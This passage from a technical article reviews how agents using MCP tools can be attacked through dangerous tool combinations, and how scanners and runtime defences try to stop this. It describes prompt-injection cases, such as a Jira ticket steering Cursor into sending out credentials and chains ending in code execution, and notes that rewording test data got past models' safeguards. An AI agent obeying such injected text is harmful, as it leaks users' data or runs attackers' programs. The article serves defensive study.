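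| Destructive | Cause irreversible damage | Delete a file or send money |

A tool can have several labels. Snyk uses AI classifiers to assign them, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025).

The labelled tools form a graph of the sequences in which the agent could call them. Almost any tool can follow any other, since data can pass between them through the model. Invariant Labs argues that a reviewer must therefore consider every possible subset of the tools, which for 20 tools means more than a million. A search for a fixed pattern of labels is much easier, since it only has to check whether the tool set includes each label in the pattern. The reference lists two patterns:

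```
untrusted content --> private data --> public sink   (data leak)
untrusted content --> destructive tool               (destruction)
```

The data leak pattern is what Willison calls the lethal trifecta. In the other pattern, an agent reads a stranger's instructions and then deletes files or sends money. Later versions may look for more patterns, since Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026) lists six codes for toxic flows in version 0.5.4.

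Snyk Labs applied the method to an attack on Cursor that the security company Zenity Labs published in August 2025. An attacker emails a company's support address, and the message becomes a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. When a developer asks Cursor to work on the ticket, instructions in the ticket lead the agent to search the developer's files for credentials and send them out. For this setup, Agent Scan warns that Jira's untrusted content, tools that read private data, and public sinks, including Cursor's own terminal, could combine to produce a leak. The scan doesn't try to produce one.

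Invariant Labs says the method also scores each flow, but its announcement doesn't explain how. Snyk has since changed the report, which from version 0.6 shows scored risks such as exposure to private data or destructive functions, according to the copy of Agent Scan's documentation in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*. The summary of these risks doesn't mention toxic flows, although the summary for version 0.5 does. A company that relies on warnings about combinations should check that its version still gives them.

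### Outside tests of Agent Scan

Invariant Labs calls toxic flow analysis "the first principled approach" to reducing the ways attackers can reach AI applications. Its announcement includes no error rates, and outside tests have mostly measured other things.

*When MCP Servers Attack* ran the scanner on deliberately malicious servers. The scanner detected only four, all with hidden instructions in their tool descriptions. That is a poor result, but the test didn't include dangerous combinations of harmless tools, which toxic flow analysis is supposed to find.

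Cankurt (2026) ran version 0.4.3 of the scanner on 33 servers for *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* and got 37 findings. Thirty-three were changes in tool definitions, mostly benign. Two were clashing tool names, and two were possible data leaks. His comparison table lists the scanner as not checking for toxic flows across tools, which contradicts its makers' documentation. Gearscope tried version 0.5.4 without the Snyk account that the analysis requires, so it could only check that the scanner found and listed an agent's components.

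Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* recommends Agent Scan, but a consultancy's recommendation is not a test of the tool. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which presents a competing tool, describes Snyk's method as combining a language model's judgement with hand-written rules. None of these sources measures how many dangerous combinations Agent Scan finds or how many of its toxic flow warnings are false.

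### Tracing data through several tools

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that is more thorough and takes more resources. It looks for data that enters from a source an attacker can influence and reaches a sink, meaning a sensitive operation such as running a command. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step fits the request, but together they lead the agent to run a stranger's program.

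The search has four stages:

1. **Find the sinks.** ChainFuzzer looks in each tool's code for functions that run system commands, execute code, contact network addresses, query databases or fill in page templates. A tool counts as a sink only if its inputs can influence what such a function receives.
2. **Work backwards.** It looks for other tools that could supply those inputs. One tool may return a web address that the next accepts, or save a file that the next reads. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would need.
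3. **Make the agent follow the chain.** A model writes a request that should lead the agent through the tools in order. If the agent goes elsewhere, ChainFuzzer finds out where and revises the request. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row.
4. **Test the sink.** ChainFuzzer puts harmful test data in the user's request or in outside content and checks whether it takes effect at the sink. If the agent's model blocks the data, ChainFuzzer tries it in another form.

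Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source applications, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT and LangChain, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. Each application had at least 2,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools examined | 998 |
| Tools that counted as sinks | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Requests that reliably led the agent through a chain | 2,213 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities confirmed | 365 |
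| Vulnerabilities that needed more than one tool | 302 |

The vulnerabilities affected 19 of the 20 applications, and 83% of the vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. More than half (200) ended with the agent running a command or code. When the researchers switched off the search for chains, they confirmed only 63.

ChainFuzzer confirmed about 15 vulnerabilities for every 100 candidate chains. The share of chains that worked may be higher, because several chains can lead to the same vulnerability. Wu and colleagues also report that 88.6% of 500 attempts succeeded, but these attempts targeted 100 vulnerabilities they had already confirmed. With the test data in its original form, only 18.2% of attempts on the same vulnerabilities succeeded. The model's own safeguards blocked many of these direct attempts, but mostly failed once ChainFuzzer changed the form of the data.

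The study took 68 hours on one desktop-class Apple computer and used 120.8 million tokens, or about 330,000 per vulnerability. Each application took 3.4 hours on average, and the first vulnerability appeared after about 19 minutes. A developer could probably run this search before a major release, but not every time a user connects another server.

### How serious the confirmed vulnerabilities are

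Most of the vulnerabilities, 225 of 365, began with harmful data in the user's own request. These matter when a company runs an agent on its servers for strangers. On a personal laptop, a user who gets an agent to run a program could usually run it directly. The other 140 began with outside content, and 65 of these ended in command or code execution. Those 65 most closely match an execution path that an outsider opens through prompt injection.

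Even those cases needed a user whose requests spelled out which tools to call. Despite that guidance, the first drafts of the requests led the agent through the whole chain in only 27% of runs, which rose to 95% after revision. People don't usually write such careful requests, so the study shows that the paths exist but not how often agents take them in ordinary use.

The standard of proof also varied. The researchers had to observe an effect to confirm code execution, but for system commands they only needed the test data to reach the function that runs them.

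Some of these applications are supposed to run code for their users. Unlike a manual audit, ChainFuzzer doesn't exclude this intended use from its findings. Wu and colleagues don't say how many findings the applications' developers accepted as faults.

They also checked 200 chains by hand and found that data could pass through every step in 183 of them. This suggests that few of the chains the search found are false positives, but it doesn't measure how many real ones the search missed.

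### Both methods on one tool set

Suppose the online shop also has a support agent with five tools:

| Tool | Description |
|---|---|
| Read ticket | Returns a customer's message |
| Look up order | Returns a customer's name, address and purchases |
| Send email | Sends a message to any address |
| Save report | Saves text in the reports folder |
| Draw chart | Draws a chart from a saved report |

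The description of the chart tool leaves something out. If a report contains formulas, the tool executes them as code.

Labels are enough to find the data leak. A classifier that correctly labels tickets as untrusted content, orders as private data and email as a public sink would trigger a warning. But nothing in the tool descriptions suggests that drawing a chart can run a program.

The source code reveals that. ChainFuzzer would mark the chart tool as a sink, then work back to the tool that saves reports and from there to the tickets:

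```
ticket --agent copies--> report --chart tool executes--> any program
```

However, it would probably miss the email leak, because its list of sinks doesn't include ordinary messages that contain private data. For these five tools, each method finds the problem the other misses.

Running the agent can settle questions that labels and code cannot. The agent might summarise the ticket instead of copying it, which would probably destroy the attacker's formula. The company's mail server might reject outside addresses, in which case the data leak is a false alarm. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) similarly notes that a path through a skill's code is not enough for an attack, because the agent decides what to pass to the skill. It also describes attacks that need no such path, because the attacker's text takes effect while the agent's shell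 is interpreting the command that starts the skill.

A short test can miss paths that take longer to complete. In this example, a ticket might go into a report on Monday, and the agent might not draw the chart until Friday. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a method for tracking information in running agents, and its tests include 30 scenarios in which data crosses between sessions or agents.

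Both methods would have trouble with the shop's coding agent, which edits files and runs the tests with a fixed command. ChainFuzzer excludes tools whose risky functions receive only fixed values, so it wouldn't treat the test tool as a sink. Neither of the two toxic flow patterns covers saving a program and then running it. An auditor would find this path without software by asking which programs execute the files the agent can edit.

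### Wrong labels and missing tools

A scanner that reads only descriptions can't detect what they omit, such as the chart tool's formulas. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studies this mismatch between descriptions and code.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a description-based scanner from the network company Cisco on 1,907 sessions, some of which used MCP servers that an attacker had tampered with. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the clean ones, so its warnings were not a useful sign of tampering. It missed reworded instructions and changes that affected only a tool's code. Cisco's scanner matched fixed text patterns, so these rates don't apply to Agent Scan's classifiers, but even a better classifier of descriptions couldn't detect a code change that left the description unchanged.

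Descriptions also cause false alarms. Cankurt reviewed 27 warnings from an earlier version of Cisco's scanner and judged only six to be genuine concerns. Eight of the others appeared because a description included an instruction to call one tool before another, which is normal documentation. Ten concerned functions the tools were supposed to have, such as taking screenshots in a browser. The scanner identified those functions correctly but had no list of intended outcomes to compare them with. Cankurt made these judgements alone, and another reviewer might classify some of the warnings differently.

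Scanners can overlook whole tools, too. Agent Scan at first examined only servers that the user had installed, so it would have missed the Jira attack, which relied on tools built into Cursor. In August 2025, Snyk Labs added an option to include these tools. According to TypingMind, Agent Scan still doesn't look for servers that Google's Gemini CLI coding agent loads from a project's own settings.

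When source code is available, auditors can read it instead of relying on tool descriptions that may be inaccurate. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) traces data through the code of open-source MCP servers. A user who connects to a company's remote server usually has only the descriptions.

### Changes after a scan

A clean scan result can become wrong the next day if the agent's tools change. If the support agent had no email tool, a label scan would find no data leak, but adding an email tool would complete the pattern. A server's developer can also replace a harmless tool with a malicious one after users have come to trust it. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

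Invariant Labs included a warning for changed tool descriptions. But such changes are common, and they made up most of the findings in Cankurt's test. People who see many harmless warnings may stop reading them. Comparing descriptions also misses a tool that changes its behaviour but keeps its old description.

Companies can run Agent Scan in the background at regular intervals. By default, these scans inspect remote servers but don't start local ones, since nobody is there to give permission, so they can't retrieve the local servers' current tool descriptions unless an administrator allows it.

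ChainFuzzer's results can go out of date even if no tool changes. Wu and colleagues note that network rules, sandbox permissions and available credentials affect which chains work. A chain that failed because the sandbox blocked a connection may succeed after an administrator allows that connection for an unrelated task.

### One tool that completes every flow

A shell can download a web page, read private files, send data out and delete things, so all four labels apply to it. Adding a shell to a tool set can fill the report with flagged combinations.

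If u tools return untrusted content, p tools read private data and s tools are public sinks, there are u × p × s ways to choose one tool for each part of a data leak. An agent with ten tools of each of the first two kinds and no public sink has 10 × 10 × 0 = 0 data leak flows. A shell can fill all three roles, so adding one gives 11 × 11 × 1 = 121 flows.

The shell causes all 121 warnings because it can fill all three roles by itself. Removing any of the other tools would shorten the list without making the agent much safer. According to MCP Directory's *Snyk Agent Scan*, an earlier version of Agent Scan showed only the top three tools in a toxic flow unless the user asked for more. This kept the report readable, but someone who removed those three tools might then get the same warning about three others.

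Grouping the warnings by the tool they share would help. ChainFuzzer's 2,388 chains end at 199 sinks, an average of 12 per sink, so a developer who makes one sink safe may fix a dozen chains at once. Wu and colleagues suggest, for example, replacing a tool that runs any command with one that fills in a fixed template and checks the inputs. That wouldn't help with the shop's test command, which is already fixed but executes files the agent can change.

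If an agent needs a shell, its developer can replace all these warnings with a single finding that the agent can run any program. Instead of reviewing each warning, the developer can then check the account the shell runs under and its sandbox.

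## Limiting combinations while the agent runs

An interpreter that checks each tool call separately can use only the tool's name and inputs. Suppose an office agent reads a salary spreadsheet, writes a summary and emails it to a mailing list. The email call names an approved tool and includes a valid address and a paragraph of text. Because the model wrote that paragraph, it may not match any text in the spreadsheet, and nothing in the call shows where the figures came from. To refuse the email, the interpreter would need a record of what the agent had read earlier.

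Several designs from 2026 try to close this gap. Some track data during the session, while others control which tools the agent can use together.

### Lists of destinations that can only shrink

In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the salary problem "permission laundering". Their program, also called ChainCaps, passes messages between an agent and its MCP servers without requiring changes to either. It labels every value, such as a file's text or a tool's result, with a list of the destinations the value may still reach. The starting lists come from manifests, which describe what each tool reads and where its output may go. These lists stay with the data, unlike capability tokens, which give rights to the program that holds them.

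When a tool combines several values, the result keeps only the destinations that appear on all their lists. The tool has a list too, which can remove destinations but never add any:

```
list(result) = list(tool) ∩ list(value 1) ∩ list(value 2) ∩ ...
```

In the salary example, suppose the agent also uses public figures for the industry, and the summary tool's own list allows everything:

| Step | Permitted destinations for the result |
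|---|---|
| 1. Read the salary file | The user's screen, the HR folder |
| 2. Fetch public industry figures | The user's screen, the HR folder, email, any website |
| 3. Summarise both | The user's screen, the HR folder |

The agent can show the summary to the user, but ChainCaps blocks any attempt to email it. Translating or rewording the summary doesn't remove the block, because each step can only keep or shorten the list. Jiang and colleagues prove that ChainCaps allows a call only if every source that contributed to it permitted that destination from the start. An exception requires a signed token that works once, for one request.

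A simple label such as "secret" can't express these rules, because the salaries may go to the HR folder but not into an email. With ten destinations, a separate label for every possible combination would require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, labels, while a list needs only ten yes-or-no entries, one for each destination.

The hardest part is tracking data through the model. ChainCaps can't determine which parts of the conversation the model used to write an email, so it also keeps one list for the entire conversation and shortens it whenever a more restricted value enters. Once the agent has read the salary file, it can't send any email, even one unrelated to salaries, until ChainCaps resets that list.

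Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks and 26 ordinary work. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, attempted each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it. Attacks succeeded in 25–68% of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in 0–4.8% with it. The models still completed 96–100% of the ordinary tasks. ChainCaps typically added about 0.13 milliseconds to a tool call.

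The researchers wrote these tasks themselves, but they also replayed 46 attacks adapted from two other test collections, and ChainCaps blocked them all. In a separate test, the share of attacks blocked fell by 17 percentage points after they removed the rule that shortens lists when values combine, a larger drop than from removing any other part.

### What one wrong description can do

ChainCaps relies on two assumptions. The manifests must describe the tools correctly, and the data must move through tool calls that ChainCaps can inspect.

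Jiang and colleagues tested the first assumption by varying the quality of the manifests:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages in the middle column match 11, 10 and 3 attacks out of 11, so this test was probably small. Still, the naive manifests did worse on both security and convenience, which suggests that careless authors don't simply trade one for the other.

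Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, argues that the share of attacks blocked is a misleading measure. An attacker needs only one confidential source whose manifest wrongly lets its data leave. If an author makes this mistake with probability p, independently for each of M sources, the chance of at least one opening is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With an error rate of 8% and 60 confidential sources, ChainCaps would block about 92% of attacks that each try one source. But the chance that at least one of the 60 sources is open is 1 − 0.92⁶⁰, or more than 99%.

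An author who misunderstands one tool tends to misunderstand others, so real mistakes aren't independent. Karunanithi had fifteen language models write manifests for 114 real tools from four MCP servers, including GitHub's. The manifests blocked 89% of attacks on average, but nine of the fifteen sets had at least one opening. Giving the models the organisation's policy reduced that number to six. Most of the remaining errors came from two small models, but one of the three most capable models also made a single mistake, which let one of 93 attacks through.

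These tests checked whether a path existed, not whether an attacker would find it. Correct manifests blocked every tested attack, so the results aren't evidence against ChainCaps' rule, but they mean someone has to check every confidential source. Karunanithi advises organisations to test manifests written by language models before relying on them.

### Merging the tools' policies

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, a system from researchers at Microsoft that makes its first decision before the agent does anything. Each tool has a policy that records how sensitive its data may be (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether that data must stay inside the organisation, whether the tool sends anything out, and where on the network it may run.

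When a session starts, the compositor merges the policies of all the session's tools and keeps the strictest value of each setting. If one tool handles Confidential data, the whole session counts as Confidential. The compositor does not start a session if the merged policy has contradictory settings.

A runtime check has to merge the restrictions on all the tools in a combination, because checking pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

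The compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must have a policy for the session's highest level of sensitivity. Taint mode drops this requirement, so tools with different levels can work together, but it still keeps anything above Public away from tools that send data out. The researchers tried every pair and every group of three from 16 policies, which covered 32 tools:

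| Combination of policies | Refused in clearance mode | Refused in taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 groups of three | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures measure strictness, not how many attacks the compositor would stop or how much useful work it would prevent. Schneider and colleagues note that the clearance figures depend on how the tools in a particular collection are spread across the four levels.

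Twenty-two of the tools resemble those of a real coding agent, so their labels suggest how the modes would affect one in practice. The file-reading tool is labeled Confidential, the to-do list tool Internal, and the shell tool Restricted. Clearance mode would therefore refuse to start an agent that had all three. Taint mode would accept the agent, but only without web search.

During a session, the compositor also checks the label of each file or record the agent opens. If the agent opens a salary record that must stay inside the company and then tries to upload something, the compositor blocks the upload and ends the session.

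Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with three walkthroughs but report no success rates. In the harmless one, an agent queries a database for public product information and posts a summary to Slack. Under the published rules, the compositor would apparently have refused this session at the start, because the database tool has a Confidential policy and Slack sends data out. The walkthroughs therefore show how the run-time check works on its own, but not in combination with the check at the start.

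### Withholding a tool until the task needs it

An auditor can use Iyer and Suresh Babu's contracts to build a capability map, and the same contracts can limit which tools the model sees while the agent runs. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, searches the contracts for a sequence of calls that reaches the user's goal, then at each step shows the model only the tools that step requires. It also hides a risky tool until an authorisation is on record, such as confirmation of an email's recipient.

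For example, an agent that only has to summarise an email never gets a tool for sending one. If the email contains an instruction to forward it to a stranger, the agent has no tool to do so. This works only if the software also rejects calls to tools the agent wasn't given, since a model might guess a tool's name.

The researchers built 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before it was authorised, and attacked each task with three differently worded injections. They first used a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction it could:

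| Tools shown to the agent | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All tools | 100% |
| Tools usable in the current state | 75% |
| Tools the next step needs, without checking authorisation | 25% |
| Risk-aware causal gating | 0% |

They then compared the last two methods on seven language models and got 25% and 0% for every model. The experiment's design largely explains this agreement, since an agent can't call a tool that the software withholds, and the 25% corresponds to the 20 tasks where the researchers had created a risky shortcut. The experiment confirms that the gate works as designed, but provides little evidence of how often real tasks offer such a shortcut.

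The gate also has to distinguish genuine authorisations from forged ones. When the researchers let injected text forge an authorisation, the success rate returned to 25%. A retrieved email must therefore never count as evidence that the user approved an action.

Gating gives limited protection against combinations because it rates each tool's risk separately. Suppose the user asks the agent to read a contract and email a colleague, and confirms the colleague's address. The gate correctly shows both tools when the task needs them, but it doesn't check what the agent writes, so the email could still include private text from the contract. ChainCaps could stop that if the contract's list didn't include email.

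### Breaking up dangerous groups

The researchers behind the CCL-Bench testing method also developed CAPSPLIT-IB, which handles groups of capabilities directly. *Unsafe Only in Combination* represents each dangerous group as a weighted hyperedge, a graph edge that can join any number of points instead of just two. A single hyperedge can therefore represent untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. When a tool call would be unsafe, CAPSPLIT-IB looks for the smallest permitted change that would make it safe. In the salary example, it might send the summary only to the user, which would keep the useful part of the task.

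The drop in attack success from 27.03% to 1.18% combines results from the AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn tests. The AgentDyn tasks were held out to check whether the method worked on unfamiliar cases. On tasks that depend on context, CAPSPLIT-IB also preserved more useful work than defences that track data flow. But such a method can only break up the groups its model includes. Someone who had never thought of Git's settings as a way to run programs would be unlikely to include a group made up of a file server and a Git server.

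### A policy for each call

Adam and colleagues propose a way to restrict tools whose descriptions may be wrong. A program analyses each tool's source code and lists what the tool can do, such as write files or use the network. The tool's developer then puts a small sandbox around each of these operations, and the program verifies that every such operation has a sandbox. With each call to the tool, the client software sends a policy specific to that call, which the sandboxes enforce.

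This lets the same tool have different permissions at different times. In the researchers' example, an agent copies a configuration file and then publishes the project. If the file contains a private key, the sandbox can hide the file from the publishing tool and still let it publish the rest of the project. The tool's permissions don't need to change if the file contains only harmless settings.

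The researchers compared four arrangements on three scenarios, each with an acceptable version and a harmful one. Only the combined design allowed all three acceptable versions and blocked all three harmful ones. A single sandbox with fixed rules let the key leak and also blocked a change to the shell's startup file that the user had asked for. Code analysis without the small sandboxes blocked all three harmful versions but also refused one acceptable task.

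The six cases show that the idea can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it fails. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, and it relies on something else to supply the right policy for each call. In the publishing scenario, for example, the researchers told the agent whether the file held a key, which a real system would have to find out for itself.

### When a tool can run any program

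The online shop's coding agent, which may edit files and run the tests, is a hard case for all these designs. Suppose ChainCaps guards it, and an attacker uses a bug report to get the agent to write a test that steals a cloud key. ChainCaps receives one call that saves text in the project folder and another that starts the tests. The test then opens the key file and connects to the attacker's server. Neither action is a tool call, so ChainCaps never attaches a list to the key and cannot block the connection.

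The test might instead print the key, which would then reach ChainCaps in the test results. The manifest determines where those results can go. An author who considers them harmless might let them go anywhere. A cautious author would assume they could contain anything the account can read and allow only the user to see them, but then the first test run would restrict the whole conversation, and the agent could no longer publish its fix.

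ChainCaps can also treat running a program as a destination, so a manifest could forbid the agent from running anything derived from a stranger's text. If applied strictly, this rule would stop the agent from running any tests after it had read a bug report.

The few attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps fit this pattern. With ChainCaps on, no attack succeeded on Qwen 3.5. On the other four models, average success rates were 5% for attacks that disguised code execution, 8% for leaks through a shell, and 8% for indirect injections. Jiang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to actions ChainCaps can't observe, such as saving a script that runs later. They conclude that stopping these attacks requires operating-system inspection or network monitoring.

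The other designs fail here for different reasons:

- **The compositor** records the shell as a tool that sends nothing outside. That is true only if something else cuts off the shell's network access. Even clearance mode lets a file writer and a code interpreter share a session, because both are Confidential, so the agent can save a program and run it.
- **Causal gating** shows the agent both the edit tool and the test tool, because the task needs them and the user wants the agent to use them.
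- **CAPSPLIT-IB** could treat writing and running code as a dangerous group, but separating them would prevent the agent from testing its work.
- **The Brown researchers' code analysis** covers the tool's own code but not the shell commands it starts, so it has to make cautious assumptions about them.

A sandbox enforced by the operating system can confine the tests without tracking where data goes. NVIDIA's mandatory controls on writes and network connections work this way. The Brown prototype similarly keeps file changes made by shell commands temporary until it has checked them, and sends the commands' network traffic through a filter that permits only certain sites.

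Such a filter still can't let the agent read posts on a social media site while preventing it from writing them, because it can only allow or block the whole site. An approved service can also be a route to somewhere else, as OpenAI's package mirror was.

Confinement and data tracking therefore work best together. If the tests run in a sandbox with no keys and no network, the manifest's claim that they send nothing out becomes true. Anything the agent sends must then go through a separate tool, where ChainCaps can check its destination. The sandbox can't make that check itself, because emails about salaries and emails about lunch use the same connection.

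### Legitimate work that gets blocked

ChainCaps completes a high share of ordinary tasks, but it wrongly blocked 45% of benign tasks chosen to be difficult. Resetting the conversation's list between tasks reduced this to 20%. The reset is safe only if the agent also starts a new conversation. Otherwise, the salaries would remain in the model's prompt after the reset removed their restrictions.

With causal gating, much depends on a single setting. The search adds up the number of steps and a penalty for risk:

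score = number of steps + λ × total risk

The search scores each route as its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, and chooses the route with the lowest score. A low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. Suppose an agent can reach its goal with one high-risk step or four low-risk steps. If λ is 0.5, the risky route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe route scores 4, so the search chooses the risky route. The gate then withholds the unauthorised tool, and the agent gets stuck. If λ is 2, the risky route scores 9, so the search chooses the safe one. In the researchers' tests, half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed when λ was 0.5, and none failed when it was 2. Giving risk too little weight therefore made the system block more work, but it didn't let any attacks through.

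Schneider and colleagues defend strict rules on the grounds that leaking data is worse than blocking a legitimate task. When the compositor blocks a legitimate task, it reports which rule was responsible and someone can correct it, whereas nobody can take back leaked data. This argument is persuasive for a company's salary records, but it depends on people fixing the rules that get in their way. They may turn the whole system off instead, as Adam and colleagues expect users to do with blanket restrictions.

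Exceptions can keep a strict system usable. ChainCaps grants them carefully, with single-use tokens, so a token for one email doesn't authorise the next. But if a person has to approve every token, a system that blocks one difficult task in five could soon flood users with the kind of requests they already approve without reading. Splitting the work into smaller sessions may work better. An agent that researches public industry figures in one session and handles salaries in another needs no exception to email the industry figures.
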